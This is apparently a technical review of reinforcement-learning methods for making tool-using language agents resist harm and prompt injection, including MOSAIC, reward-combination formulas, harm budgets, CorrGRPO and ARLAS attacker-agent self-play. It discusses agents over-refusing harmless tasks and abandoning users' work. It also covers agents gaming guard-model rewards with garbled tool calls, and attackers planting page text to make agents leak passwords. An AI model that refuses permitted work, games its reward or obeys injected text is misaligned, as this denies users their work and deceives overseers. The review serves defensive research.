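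Liu and colleagues took two precautions against the kind of collapse seen in GLM-4.7-Flash. First, they left every trajectory with a corrupted or cut-off tool call out of the update. A garbled call does nothing, so a guard model is likely to rate it safe, and the agent could otherwise learn to earn the safety reward by producing such calls. Leaving them out removes that reward but adds no penalty, whereas the other studies use format rewards and penalties. Second, they grouped the tasks in threes: an ordinary task, the same task with injected instructions, and a malicious request in the same setting, all in the same or neighbouring batches. An agent that refuses everything then does well on the malicious request but badly on the ordinary task. The trained agents kept their ability to call functions, but every reinforcement-learning result in the table includes both precautions, so it is unclear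 how much each contributed.

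## Scoring behaviour by comparing pairs of trajectories

Agarwal and colleagues have a judge, GPT-4o, read two trajectories for the same task and pick the better one, whereas rules, rubrics and guard models score each trajectory by itself. Their method, MOSAIC, also sets a fixed format for the agent's turns, with a separate place to think about safety and a tool for refusing. They first presented it with three models at an ICLR 2026 workshop, and the ICML version adds a fourth, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. The figures below are for the first three.

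### Plan, check, then act or refuse

In each turn, the agent first writes a plan. It may then check, in a separately tagged block, whether the next action could do harm, expose sensitive data, change permissions or have irreversible effects. After that it calls an ordinary tool, gives a final answer, or calls the refusal tool with a reason. The agent itself decides when to open a safety-check block, and the training is meant to teach it when a check is worth the tokens.

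When refusal is a tool call, a program can count refusals exactly, whereas Sha and colleagues needed a classifier and Loye and colleagues needed a guard model. But refusing also ends the attempt. If the agent in the file-deletion task finds a log marked "keep", it can instead ask the user a question in its final answer, but that ends the attempt too. Agarwal and colleagues write that the agent can pause to ask for clarification, but none of the actions they define keeps the task open while the agent waits for a reply.

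### How four trajectories get their scores

GPT-4o compares each of the four trajectories for a task with the other three. A win earns 1 point and a tie 0.5, so a trajectory can earn between 0 and 3 points. Two smaller terms complete the reward:

reward = comparison score (0 to 3) + format score (0 to 2) − length penalty

The length penalty is zero for a turn of up to 400 tokens and grows by one point for every further 400.

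Under the judge's short instructions, the agent should refuse a harmful task immediately rather than try to complete it safely. It should not refuse a harmless task, even if faulty tools prevent it from finishing. In borderline cases, the judge should prefer helpful completion to refusal. The judge also reads the agent's plans and safety checks, which Agarwal and colleagues say made training converge better. Showing the judge these plans might also teach the agent to write reassuring ones, but they do not test this.

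Their worked example is a task from Agent-SafetyBench. The user asks for a summary of recent research on the frequencies used in sound-wave therapy, and the agent has tools that list and read files. The table gives the judge's verdicts and the resulting GRPO advantages. The mean score is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.79. The calculation assumes that all four trajectories have the same format score and length penalty.

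| Trajectory | Won / tied / lost | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, because medical research needs professional expertise | 2 / 0 / 1 | 2 | +0.63 |
| Answers from general knowledge, with a caution | 0 / 2 / 1 | 1 | −0.63 |
| Lists frequency ranges from memory | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| Finds a research file, reads it and summarises it | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2.5 | +1.26 |

The trajectory that reads the file deserves first place, but the refusal in second place is harder to defend. The request looks harmless, and the judge's instructions discourage refusing harmless or borderline tasks, yet this update makes the agent more likely to refuse such a question. Agarwal and colleagues call refusal the "preferred failure mode" here because an answer from memory could spread false medical information. The verdicts are also slightly inconsistent. Reading the file beat refusing, and refusing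 beat the general answer, but the judge called reading the file and the general answer a tie.

Pairwise scores rank trajectories only within their group. Each comparison awards one point in total, so four trajectories always share six points and average 1.5, however good or bad they are. For example, four attempts at the file-deletion task might delete one file, five files, twenty files and the whole folder, all of which the user wanted to keep. A judge that ranks them by damage would give them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and their advantages would be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four careful attempts, ranked by how clearly they report to the user, would get the same scores and advantages.

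The update therefore reinforces the attempt that wrongly deleted a single file, because it was the least bad of the four. This still moves the agent towards causing less damage, whereas a yes/no score would have failed all four attempts and given no signal. But the comparison score cannot mark a whole group of attempts as unacceptable.

Comparing every pair also takes more computation as groups grow. Four trajectories make six pairs, eight make 28, and the groups of 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments would make 2,016.

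### A judge that favours the first trajectory

In one training run, GPT-4o picked the trajectory it was shown first in about 60% of comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues randomise the order, so the bias favours no kind of trajectory on average, but it still adds noise. To estimate roughly how much, suppose that GPT-4o either judges correctly or picks the first trajectory regardless of its content. To reach 60%, it would have to do the latter in one comparison in five. Half of those picks would be right by chance, so about one verdict in ten would be wrong.

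This noise matters most when the trajectories hardly differ. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so an arbitrary ranking of four near-identical attempts produces advantages as large as a well-founded ranking would. The judge can declare a tie, which helps. Running it twice with the order swapped, and counting a disagreement as a tie, would remove most of the bias but double the number of judge calls.

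Agarwal and colleagues also report that the judge's verdicts became more consistent as training went on, and they suggest that the judge was converging on a stable boundary. But training does not update the judge, GPT-4o, so the change must come from the trajectories, which may have become easier to tell apart.

### The training run

Some of the training tasks from Agent-SafetyBench are harmful, some are harmless, and some can be done either safely or unsafely. Each trajectory can have up to 20 turns and 5,000 response tokens. Each batch has four tasks, and the learning rate is one millionth. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many updates or passes through the data they used, or how long training took. One pass through the roughly 2,000 tasks would take about 500 batches and 8,000 trajectories, and GPT-4o would make about 12,000 comparisons if it judged each pair once.

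### Three models that end up close together

The table shows each model before and after training. Direct injection puts the attacker's instruction in the user's prompt, and indirect injection puts it in a tool result.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is better) | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks refused (higher is better) | 0.74 → 0.87 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
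| AgentHarm, harmless tasks refused (lower is better) | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.43 → 0.19 |
| AgentHarm, score on harmless tasks not refused (higher is better) | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
| Agent Security Bench, direct injection success (lower is better) | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.29 | 0.19 → 0.28 |
| Agent Security Bench, indirect injection success (lower is better) | 0.40 → 0.33 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.28 → 0.39 |
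| Agent Security Bench, completion without attack (higher is better) | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.44 → 0.85 | 0.78 → 0.91 |

Qwen2.5-7B improves the most in safety. Its harm score halves, mainly because the model refuses more often. Among the harmful tasks it does not refuse, the score falls only from 0.58 to 0.52. But it also completes fewer ordinary tasks on Agent Security Bench.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking was already fairly safe on AgentHarm, and training mainly improved its task completion. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to fewer unproductive reasoning loops, which is plausible, but the safety judge may have had little to do with it. Before training, the model wrote an average of 1,172 tokens per turn on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. A turn of that length carries a penalty of 1.9 points, nearly as much as losing two comparisons. After training, the average was 262 tokens, which is not penalised. The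 completion measure also depends on the agent giving a final answer inside the required tags before its turns run out, and does not appear to check whether the answer is right. A reward for correct format and short turns would raise this measure by itself. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, where the grading does check the work, the model's overall score falls slightly after training, from about 0.57 to 0.54 if refused tasks count as zero.

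Phi-4 changes in the opposite direction from Qwen2.5-7B. It refuses far fewer harmless tasks and completes more of them, but its harm score rises and both kinds of injection succeed more often. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off but call the losses small. The success rate of indirect injections rises from 0.28 to 0.39, a larger change than Qwen2.5-7B's improvement on the same test.

They describe these results as "model-adaptive", meaning that the method corrects each model's main weakness. A simpler explanation is that one judge with one set of instructions moves every model towards the same threshold for refusing. Before training, the three models refused between 74% and 94% of the harmful tasks. Afterwards they refused 87%, 89% and 88%, and their harm scores were within 0.01 of each other. Phi-4 started above the threshold, so training lowered its refusal rate. The injection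 results fit this explanation less well.

The safety checks do not explain all the gains either. Qwen3-4B-Thinking became much more resistant to direct injection even though, after training, it writes a safety check in only 0.1% of its turns on AgentHarm, compared with 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30.5% for Phi-4. It used the checks before training, and the length penalty may have discouraged them.

Two further tests cover fewer models. Agarwal and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B rises from 21.0% to 28.5% in the basic multi-turn category of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or 15 more tasks out of 200. It gains one or two points (two to four tasks) in each of the other three multi-turn categories, which cover missing functions, missing parameters and long contexts. On PrivacyLens, Qwen2.5-7B's leakage falls from 0.32 to 0.26 and its helpfulness rises slightly. Phi-4's leakage also falls,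 from 0.38 to 0.32, but its helpfulness drops from 0.87 to 0.76. GPT-4o was both the training judge and the grader for PrivacyLens, so these results are not fully independent of the training.

### Pairs against single verdicts

Agarwal and colleagues trained two altered versions of Qwen2.5-7B to find out which parts of MOSAIC matter. One replaces the comparisons with a pointwise judge, which labels a single trajectory as appropriate or inappropriate. The other leaves out the safety-check block but keeps the refusal tool.

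| Measure | Pointwise judge | No safety check | Full MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Harm score on tasks not refused (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Harmless tasks refused (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Score on harmless tasks not refused (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
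| Direct injection success (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Direct injections refused | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Indirect injection success (lower is better) | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Indirect injections refused | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Completion without attack (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

On most measures, comparing pairs of trajectories works better than judging each one separately, but it leads agents to refuse more harmless tasks and complete fewer tasks. Each figure seems to come from one training run, so the smaller gaps may be noise, though all the safety measures favour comparing pairs.

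The reason is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues point to the timing of unsafe acts, and their project page gives an example in which an early refusal and a late one both score zero. But the pointwise judge's instructions also require the agent to refuse a harmful task straight away, so a judge that followed them would pass the early refusal and fail the late one.

Other differences could explain the result. A yes/no verdict is often the same for all four trajectories, so the group gets no safety signal. The comparison score also combines three verdicts on each trajectory, so a single mistake matters less. Agarwal and colleagues do not state how many points an "appropriate" verdict earned. If it earned one, compared with three for winning every comparison, safety would have carried less weight relative to the format score under yes/no scoring.

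The ablation therefore supports comparisons over yes/no verdicts, but it does not test comparisons against graded scores such as rubrics. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for rubrics. If a judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, the weighted totals show which of two responses is better, but the marks can't be worked out from a comparison. For example, if a rubric requires a final answer and supporting reasoning, the marks show which of these a response lacks, while a comparison shows only that another response scored higher.

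Rubric scores cover only the criteria that someone wrote down. A criterion such as "refuses before opening the sensitive page" would capture the timing that Agarwal and colleagues care about, and Loye and colleagues' rubrics can include conditions on the order of tool calls. A judge that compares whole trajectories might catch a bad action that no criterion covers, though its verdict would not identify the action.

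### Training without the safety check

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on Agent Security Bench, removing the explicit safety checks lowers refusals and increases attack success for direct injection. But indirect injection succeeds less often without the checks (24% of cases against 33%). The version without checks also completes more ordinary tasks (0.94 against 0.84) and refuses fewer harmless ones. The paper concludes that the checks are necessary, and says that removing them weakens safety on the benchmark without limiting this claim to direct injection. Its main-text ablation table leaves out the indirect-injection results, which are in the appendix.

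Under indirect injection, full MOSAIC follows the attacker in 33% of cases and refuses in 61%. The other 6% covers every other outcome, including finishing the user's task. The version without checks follows the attacker in 24% of cases and refuses in 28%, leaving 48% for other outcomes. Some of those trajectories may have run out of turns, but this version completes 94% of tasks when there is no attack, so it probably finished the user's task in many of them. For a user whose data contains a planted instruction, the version without checks looks both safer and more useful.

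It does worse on openly malicious requests, refusing only 59% of them. Its harm score stays fairly low (0.12) partly because it is less competent at AgentHarm's multi-step tasks, as its low score on the harmless tasks suggests. So the checks help the agent refuse malicious users, but they may make it stop too readily when an innocent user's task involves a malicious tool result.

The printed example of an agent without checks is weak evidence for the checks. A user wants to raise the prices in a shop, and the agent raises the price of bread from $2 to $3. The project page presents this as price gouging that went ahead without explicit scrutiny. But in its plan, the agent mentions price gouging, twice considers legal and ethical limits, and decides, debatably, that the increase is acceptable.

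### GPT-4o and GPT-5, with and without a refusal tool

Agarwal and colleagues also claim that their small trained models are safer agents than GPT-4o and GPT-5 running without the MOSAIC format. The comparison depends heavily on that condition. The table shows the effect of giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 the prompt, the safety-check block and the refusal tool, with no training.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Trained open models |
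|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harm score (lower is better) | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.08 to 0.09 |
| Harmful tasks refused (higher is better) | 0.00 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| Harmless tasks refused (lower is better) | 0.00 → 0.19 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Direct injection success (lower is better) | 0.76 → 0.21 | 0.42 → 0.26 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Indirect injection success (lower is better) | 0.67 → 0.27 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.33 to 0.43 |

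Without the refusal tool, both models have a refusal rate of exactly zero. This probably reflects how refusals are counted more than how the models behave. If only calls to the tool count, a model without it scores zero even if it declines in plain text. GPT-5's harm score is only 0.11, which would be surprising for an agent that tried to carry out every malicious task.

The open models evidently had the tool before training, since they already refused most harmful tasks. At that stage their harm scores (0.06 to 0.18) were already lower than that of GPT-4o without the tool (0.31), and two of the three had lower scores than GPT-5. Much of the open models' lead therefore existed before any reinforcement learning. When every model has the tool, GPT-4o and GPT-5 have slightly lower harm scores than the trained open models.

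Agarwal and colleagues describe the two groups as broadly comparable under equal conditions and say the remaining differences are mostly in direct injection. But the gap between GPT-5 and the trained open models is far wider in indirect injection, where attacks succeed in 2% of cases against GPT-5 and in at least 33% against the open models.

A refusal tool can also make an agent abandon legitimate tasks, as it did with GPT-5. Without the tool, GPT-5 followed the planted instruction in 3% of cases and registered no refusals, so it presumably ignored most of the attacks and carried on with the user's task. With the tool, it refused in 65% of cases, and attack success fell by only one percentage point. Each refusal ended the user's task, but Agarwal and colleagues count the higher refusal rate as an improvement.

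## Combining the safety score with the task score

When a task score and a safety score conflict, the formula that combines them determines what the agent learns. As before, U is 1 if the agent completed the task, S is 1 if it behaved safely, and each is otherwise 0. In the file-deletion task, four attempts might turn out as follows:

- Unsafe success (U = 1, S = 0): the agent deletes the old logs along with files that the user wanted to keep.
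- Safe success (1, 1): it deletes only the old logs.
- Safe failure (0, 1): it stops without deleting anything.
- Unsafe failure (0, 0): it deletes files that the user wanted and leaves the old logs.

There are four main ways to combine the scores:

- Weighted sum: reward = U + w × S, where the designer picks the weight w.
- Product: reward = U × S, which pays only for safe success.
- Constraint: the designer sets a budget for the average rate of harm, and training maximises task success within it. The reward is U − λ × (1 − S). The penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes after each batch: new λ = λ + step size × (harm rate − budget), but never below zero.
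- Separate normalisation: the trainer computes a GRPO advantage for each score and adds the two: advantage = (U − mean U) / standard deviation of U + w × (S − mean S) / standard deviation of S.

The table gives each attempt's reward, then its advantage. Separate normalisation has no combined reward, so its column gives only the advantage.

| Trajectory | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = ½ | Product | Constraint, λ = 2 | Separate, w = 1 |
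|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe success | 1, 0.00 | 1, +0.45 | 0, −0.58 | −1, −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Safe success | 2, +1.41 | 1.5, +1.34 | 1, +1.73 | 1, +1.34 | +2.00 |
| Safe failure | 1, 0.00 | 0.5, −0.45 | 0, −0.58 | 0, +0.45 | 0.00 |
| Unsafe failure | 0, −1.41 | 0, −1.34 | 0, −0.58 | −2, −1.34 | −2.00 |

Every formula gives the highest reward for completing the task safely. When the safety and task scores are added with equal weights, completing the task unsafely earns the same reward as failing it safely. With a safety weight of one half, unsafe success earns more than safe failure. When the scores are multiplied, safe failure earns no more than unsafe success.

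Adding the safety score to the task score with a weight of 2 still rewards a lot of risk-taking. With a safety weight of w, an agent that stops earns w. An agent that goes ahead, with chance p of completing the task and chance q of doing harm, earns p + w × (1 − q) on average, which is more than w whenever p is greater than w × q. With w = 2 and an 80% chance of success, the agent gains by going ahead until the chance of harm reaches 40%. Lowering that threshold to 1% would take a weight of 80. If the scores are multiplied instead, stopping earns nothing, so the agent never gains by stopping, however dangerous the action. Sha and colleagues, who multiply their checks, avoid this on malicious requests by counting a refusal as the correct behaviour.

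A constraint amounts to a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. The rewards U − λ × (1 − S) and U + λ × S differ only by a constant, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. In the example, half the trajectories are harmful. With a harm budget of 10% and a step size of 0.5, λ would rise by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2 after this batch. If the harm rate stayed the same, five such updates would raise λ from 0 to 1, at which point unsafe success would no longer rank above safe failure. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of harm, which is usually easier to justify than a weight.

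### What separate normalisation changes

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* against adding the scores before GRPO normalises them, because this erases differences between groups. For example, if two attempts are each given two yes/no scores, and one earns no points while the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size). If the better attempt earns both points, the advantages are the same. GDPO normalises each score separately, adds the results and then rescales them across the batch. In the second case, this gives advantages of −1.41 and +1.41 before rescaling, so an attempt that is better on both scores is reinforced more strongly.

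But GDPO doesn't break the tie between unsafe success and safe failure. The paper describes three attempts that each total one point, two earning it on one score and the third on the other, and claims that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. The advantages for each score are non-zero, but those for one score are the exact opposite of those for the other, so they cancel when the scores are weighted equally. Under either method, the agent therefore learns nothing from a group containing only unsafe successes and safe failures.

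In other groups, separate normalisation changes the balance between the scores in a way the designer may not expect, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whichever outcome is rarer. With equal weights, a plain sum would give an unsafe success and a safe failure the same score. Suppose that two of four attempts complete the task and one of those two is the group's only unsafe attempt. With separate normalisation, the unsafe success gets an advantage of −0.73 and the safe failures get −0.42. If instead only one attempt completes the task, and both that attempt and one of the three failures are unsafe, the unsafe success gets +0.73 and the safe failures get +0.42.

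The GDPO experiments cover tool calling, mathematics and coding, with no safety reward. In tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the averages were 40.9% and 39.2%. The mathematics experiments are more relevant to safety because they combine an easy reward, for short answers, with a hard one, for correct answers. The models first learned to give short answers, which lowered their accuracy, and halving the weight on the length reward made little difference. Refusing is also easier than completing a task, so a moderate change in weights may have little effect on an agent that has learned to refuse.

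Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the reward for brevity only if the answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Treating safety the same way would be a mistake. If the agent earned the easier reward, safety, only when it completed the task, unsafe success would rank above safe failure. Instead, the task reward (U) has to depend on the safety reward (S), with a total reward of S + U × S. This gives 2 points for safe success, 1 for safe failure and 0 for both unsafe outcomes. But the agent can still gain by taking risks. If success and harm are independent and success has an 80% chance, going ahead has a higher expected reward than stopping safely until the chance of harm reaches 44%.

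### Rare violations and the choice of training tasks

None of these formulas helps when all the trajectories in a group are equally safe. Suppose that 1 trajectory in 1,000 is harmful. A group of eight then has a 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%, chance of containing at least one. The other 99.2% of groups provide no safety signal, however large w or λ is. Larger groups help only a little, since a group of 64 contains a harmful trajectory about 6% of the time.

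Rare harm is also hard to measure against a budget. If the true harm rate were 1 in 1,000, about 60% of batches of 512 trajectories (64 tasks with eight trajectories each) would contain no violation. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, λ would fall slightly after most batches and jump after the others, even though the true harm rate was ten times the budget throughout.

The training tasks therefore must be ones the current model sometimes misbehaves on. If the model does harm in 10% of its attempts at a task, a group of eight attempts contains both safe and harmful ones 57% of the time. At a 50% rate, nearly every group contains both. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) selected tasks this way for a 2-billion-parameter chat model that answers questions about images. He sampled four answers to each of 598 harmful prompts, kept the 130 that produced both harmful and harmless answers, and trained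 on 120 of them.

Selecting tasks in this way has drawbacks. The harm rate on hand-picked prompts is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, so a 10% budget on those prompts does not limit harm to 10% elsewhere. The tasks also go out of date as the model improves, so the trainer has to look for new ones, perhaps with an attacker that adapts to the agent. Finally, the safety term cannot directly discourage a kind of accident that no training task provokes.

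### CorrGRPO on agents under prompt injection

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained agents with an equally weighted sum. The agent earns 1 point if it completes the user's task despite an injected instruction and 1 point if the attacker fails, and AgentDojo's own programs check both. The training set has 1,584 AgentDojo cases, with four trajectories sampled for each. The study compares plain GRPO with a version that keeps the summed reward but changes the denominator:

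advantage = (reward − group mean) / √(sum of all correlations between the scores)

The sum includes each score's correlation with itself, which is 1, so the denominator for two scores with correlation r is √(2 + 2r). This is meant to stop a score with a large numerical range from dominating the normalisation. Hu and colleagues compared their method with GDPO only on coding problems, where it had the higher average at all four model sizes, so there is no GDPO result for agents under attack.

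All the figures in the table are percentages. "Clean" means task success without an attack and "attacked" means task success under attack.

| Model | Training | AgentDojo, clean | AgentDojo, attacked | AgentDojo, attack success | Agent Security Bench, clean | Agent Security Bench, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 28.6 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 52.4 | 66.9 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 9.8 |
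| Qwen2.5-3B | CorrGRPO | 95.2 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 26.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.1 | 30.5 | 11.3 | 64.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 90.5 | 80.0 | 0.3 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CorrGRPO | 85.7 | 83.1 | 1.3 | 59.8 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 71.4 | 32.3 | 19.5 | 60.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 85.7 | 77.2 | 2.1 | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | CorrGRPO | 85.7 | 75.1 | 1.5 | 70.0 | 61.8 |

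Each kind of training makes the agents much better at AgentDojo and reduces successful attacks. The choice between the two matters less than it appears from the percentages. The clean test has only 21 cases, so 90.5% and 85.7% are one task apart. Of the 390 attacks on each trained 3B model, 0 succeed after GRPO and 6 after the other method. The corresponding counts are 1 and 5 for the 7B model, and 8 and 6 for the 8B model.

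On Agent Security Bench, which was not part of the training, plain GRPO cut the 7B model's clean task success from 64.8% to 30.0%, while CorrGRPO lowered it by five points. The 3B model's attack success rate rose slightly, from 8.0% before training to 9.0% with GRPO and 9.3% with CorrGRPO.

The paper also reports a joint score, which averages clean and attacked task success but counts any case where the attack succeeds as zero. Qwen3-8B scores 58.6% with CorrGRPO and 57.4% with GRPO. The zeros for successful attacks lower its average task success by 7.2 points with CorrGRPO, 3.4 with GRPO and 6.1 without training, so CorrGRPO leads on this benchmark because the model completes more tasks. On InjecAgent, however, all three models had a lower attack success rate with CorrGRPO than with GRPO (8.0% against 13.9% for Qwen3-8B).

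The new denominator seems unlikely to matter much for these agents. Within a group, it multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive number, so unsafe success still gets the same advantage as safe failure. For two equally weighted yes/no scores and groups of four, that number is always between 0.50 and 0.58, so CorrGRPO does little here beyond roughly halving the reward signal relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That seems a small change to take the 3B model from 11 to 20 of the 21 clean tasks. Each result seems to come from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

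The security reward probably contributed little to the 3B model's training. Before training, attacks on the model succeeded in only 3.9% of test cases. If that rate held evenly across the training cases, about 14% of its groups of four trajectories would contain a successful attack. In the other groups, only task completion could make the trajectories' rewards differ.

### Harm budgets in chat, driving and robot control

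As of October 2026, no published study seems to train a tool-using language agent under a budget for harm. One of the two nearest cases is *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), a proof of concept in which a model navigates a small text world with danger zones. The other, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), uses multipliers with multi-turn agents, but its budgets appear to limit resource use. The clearest evidence on harm comes from chat models and from models that control vehicles and robots.

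The best-known method for chat models is Safe RLHF. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it, the trainer fits one model to judgements of which answer is better and another to judgements of which is less safe. The trainer then adjusts a multiplier to keep the average harm score under a threshold.

Han's image-and-text model shows one way a budget can fail with GRPO. Normalising the summed reward can cancel the multiplier, λ. If all four trajectories in a group complete the task and one is harmful, the harmful one gets an advantage of −1.73 whether λ is 0.1 or 10. Han's reward for harmful prompts has no separate task score, so λ cancels completely on those prompts. λ rose above 3, yet 10.2% of answers to held-out harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% under GRPO with no budget.

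The other failure comes from the scorer. A multiplier depends on an accurate average score, while GRPO's comparison within a group only needs the answers to be ranked correctly. Han's scorer overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, and his limit on refusals of harmless requests was 10%. Even a model that never refused would have appeared to exceed that limit, so the multiplier kept pushing against refusal although the true rate was about 2%. Correcting the scorer with a few hundred labelled answers and normalising each score separately lowered the harm rate to 4.8%, averaged over three runs. On 100 harmless queries that look risky, refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0%.

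Even then, the rate of harm on new prompts did not match the budget. In another set of runs, budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% produced harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Han also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps the multiplier in the update, and the harm rate fell to 6.1%. In the GDPO tool-calling experiments, the same change prevented the model from learning the output format at all.

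*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compares constraints with a product in training a 3-billion-parameter model to plan driving routes. The product is the benchmark's score, which drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or breaks certain other rules. Training with this score as the reward lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612, while training with constraints and separate normalisation raised it to 0.774. The best fixed weights reached 0.623, but Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets, so a better-chosen weight might have closed some of the gap. Training with constraints aimed for 99% compliance with each rule, but the car stayed within the drivable area in only 92.8% of test scenes, up from 78.9%. It also made less progress along its route.

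*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same method to a robot arm that has to avoid obstacles. The arm practises inside a model that predicts video of the results of its actions, so collisions during training cause no damage. The share of tasks it completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points above that of the best of six other systems. It only roughly matched the best competitor when obstacles were in places it had not trained on. The other systems differ from SafeDojo in more than the constraint, so the gain cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

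A budget on average harm does not guarantee that any single trajectory is safe, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. This matters for an agent that can delete files or send money, because it could meet a 1% budget and still wipe the folder of one user in a hundred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the agent may also exceed the budget while the multiplier is still adjusting, and Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the multiplier can oscillate. Exceeding the budget does no damage in a sandbox, but if the multiplier oscillates, the final model's safety may depend on when in the cycle training stopped.

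## Training against injected instructions

An agent trained against a fixed set of attacks can learn to resist those attacks and little else. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B against fixed injection templates, once with GRPO and once with PPO. They tested both versions with template attacks and with an attacker model that rewrites its injections in response to the agent's actions. GRPO cut the success rate of template attacks from 13.1% to 6.2%, but cut the rate for adaptive attacks only from 41.3% to 39.8%. PPO lowered the two rates further, to 5.0% and 31.0%.

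An agent trained on a fixed set of attacks, such as the AgentDojo cases used for CorrGRPO, may learn to recognise their wording without learning to treat all text in tool results as data. The set also provides no further security signal once the agent resists every attack in it.

Joint training replaces the fixed set with an attacker model that learns at the same time as the agent:

1. The attacker reads the task and the page or tool result that the agent is about to see, and writes an injection.
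2. The environment inserts the injection, and the agent takes its turn.
3. At the end, a program or a judge model determines whether the agent obeyed the attacker and whether it completed the user's task.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both models. The attacker earns its reward when the agent fails, and the agent earns its reward for finishing the task without obeying the attacker.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an early version of this for chat models in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, with one model playing both attacker and defender. They argue that if attackers and defenders take turns training instead, the attackers overfit to exploits that no longer work and the defenders always lag behind new ones.

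### A web agent and its attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, brought joint training to agents that use tools. Their method, ARLAS, uses BrowserGym, a set of web tasks in which the agent reads pages as simplified text. The agent's prompt contains invented personal details, such as a password, and the attacker adds text to each page to make the agent leak them. A program searches the agent's tool calls for the details. The rewards come at the end of an attempt:

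- If the agent leaks the details, the attacker gets +1 and the agent −1.
- If the agent completes the task, the attacker gets −1 and the agent +1.
- If the agent fails or runs out of steps, both get −1.

The paper calls this a zero-sum game, but both sides lose in the third case, so the attacker gains nothing by merely confusing the agent. The agent loses as much by stopping safely as by leaking a password, so it has no reason to stop when a page looks dangerous. That suits injection attacks, where the agent should usually ignore the planted text and continue its task.

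An agent that trains only against the newest attacker can lose its resistance to older ones, and the two models may then keep repeating the same attacks and defenses. ARLAS therefore trains the agent against attackers chosen at random from all earlier versions, while the attacker always trains against the newest agent.

The study trained Gemma3 12B and Qwen3 14B. The attacker and the agent first imitated successful attempts by larger models, because the untrained models rarely succeeded at attacking or at the tasks. They then trained for 15 rounds with GRPO, with 128 tasks, 16 attempts per task and at most five steps per attempt. The table shows Gemma3 12B's results on web tasks it had not trained on, before any training and after all of it.

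| Attacker | Leaks, % (lower is better) | Task success, % (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38 → 56 |
| Untrained | 2 → 3 | 31 → 48 |
| After imitation | 16 → 11 | 24 → 44 |
| After 15 rounds | 55 → 37 | 15 → 33 |

The attacker improved faster than the agent during training. When each agent faced the attacker from its own stage of training, the leak rate rose from 22% after imitation to 37% after 15 rounds. Also training against earlier attackers helped somewhat. In a separate comparison, the final attacker succeeded 34% of the time against the full method and 41% of the time against a version trained only on the newest attacker.

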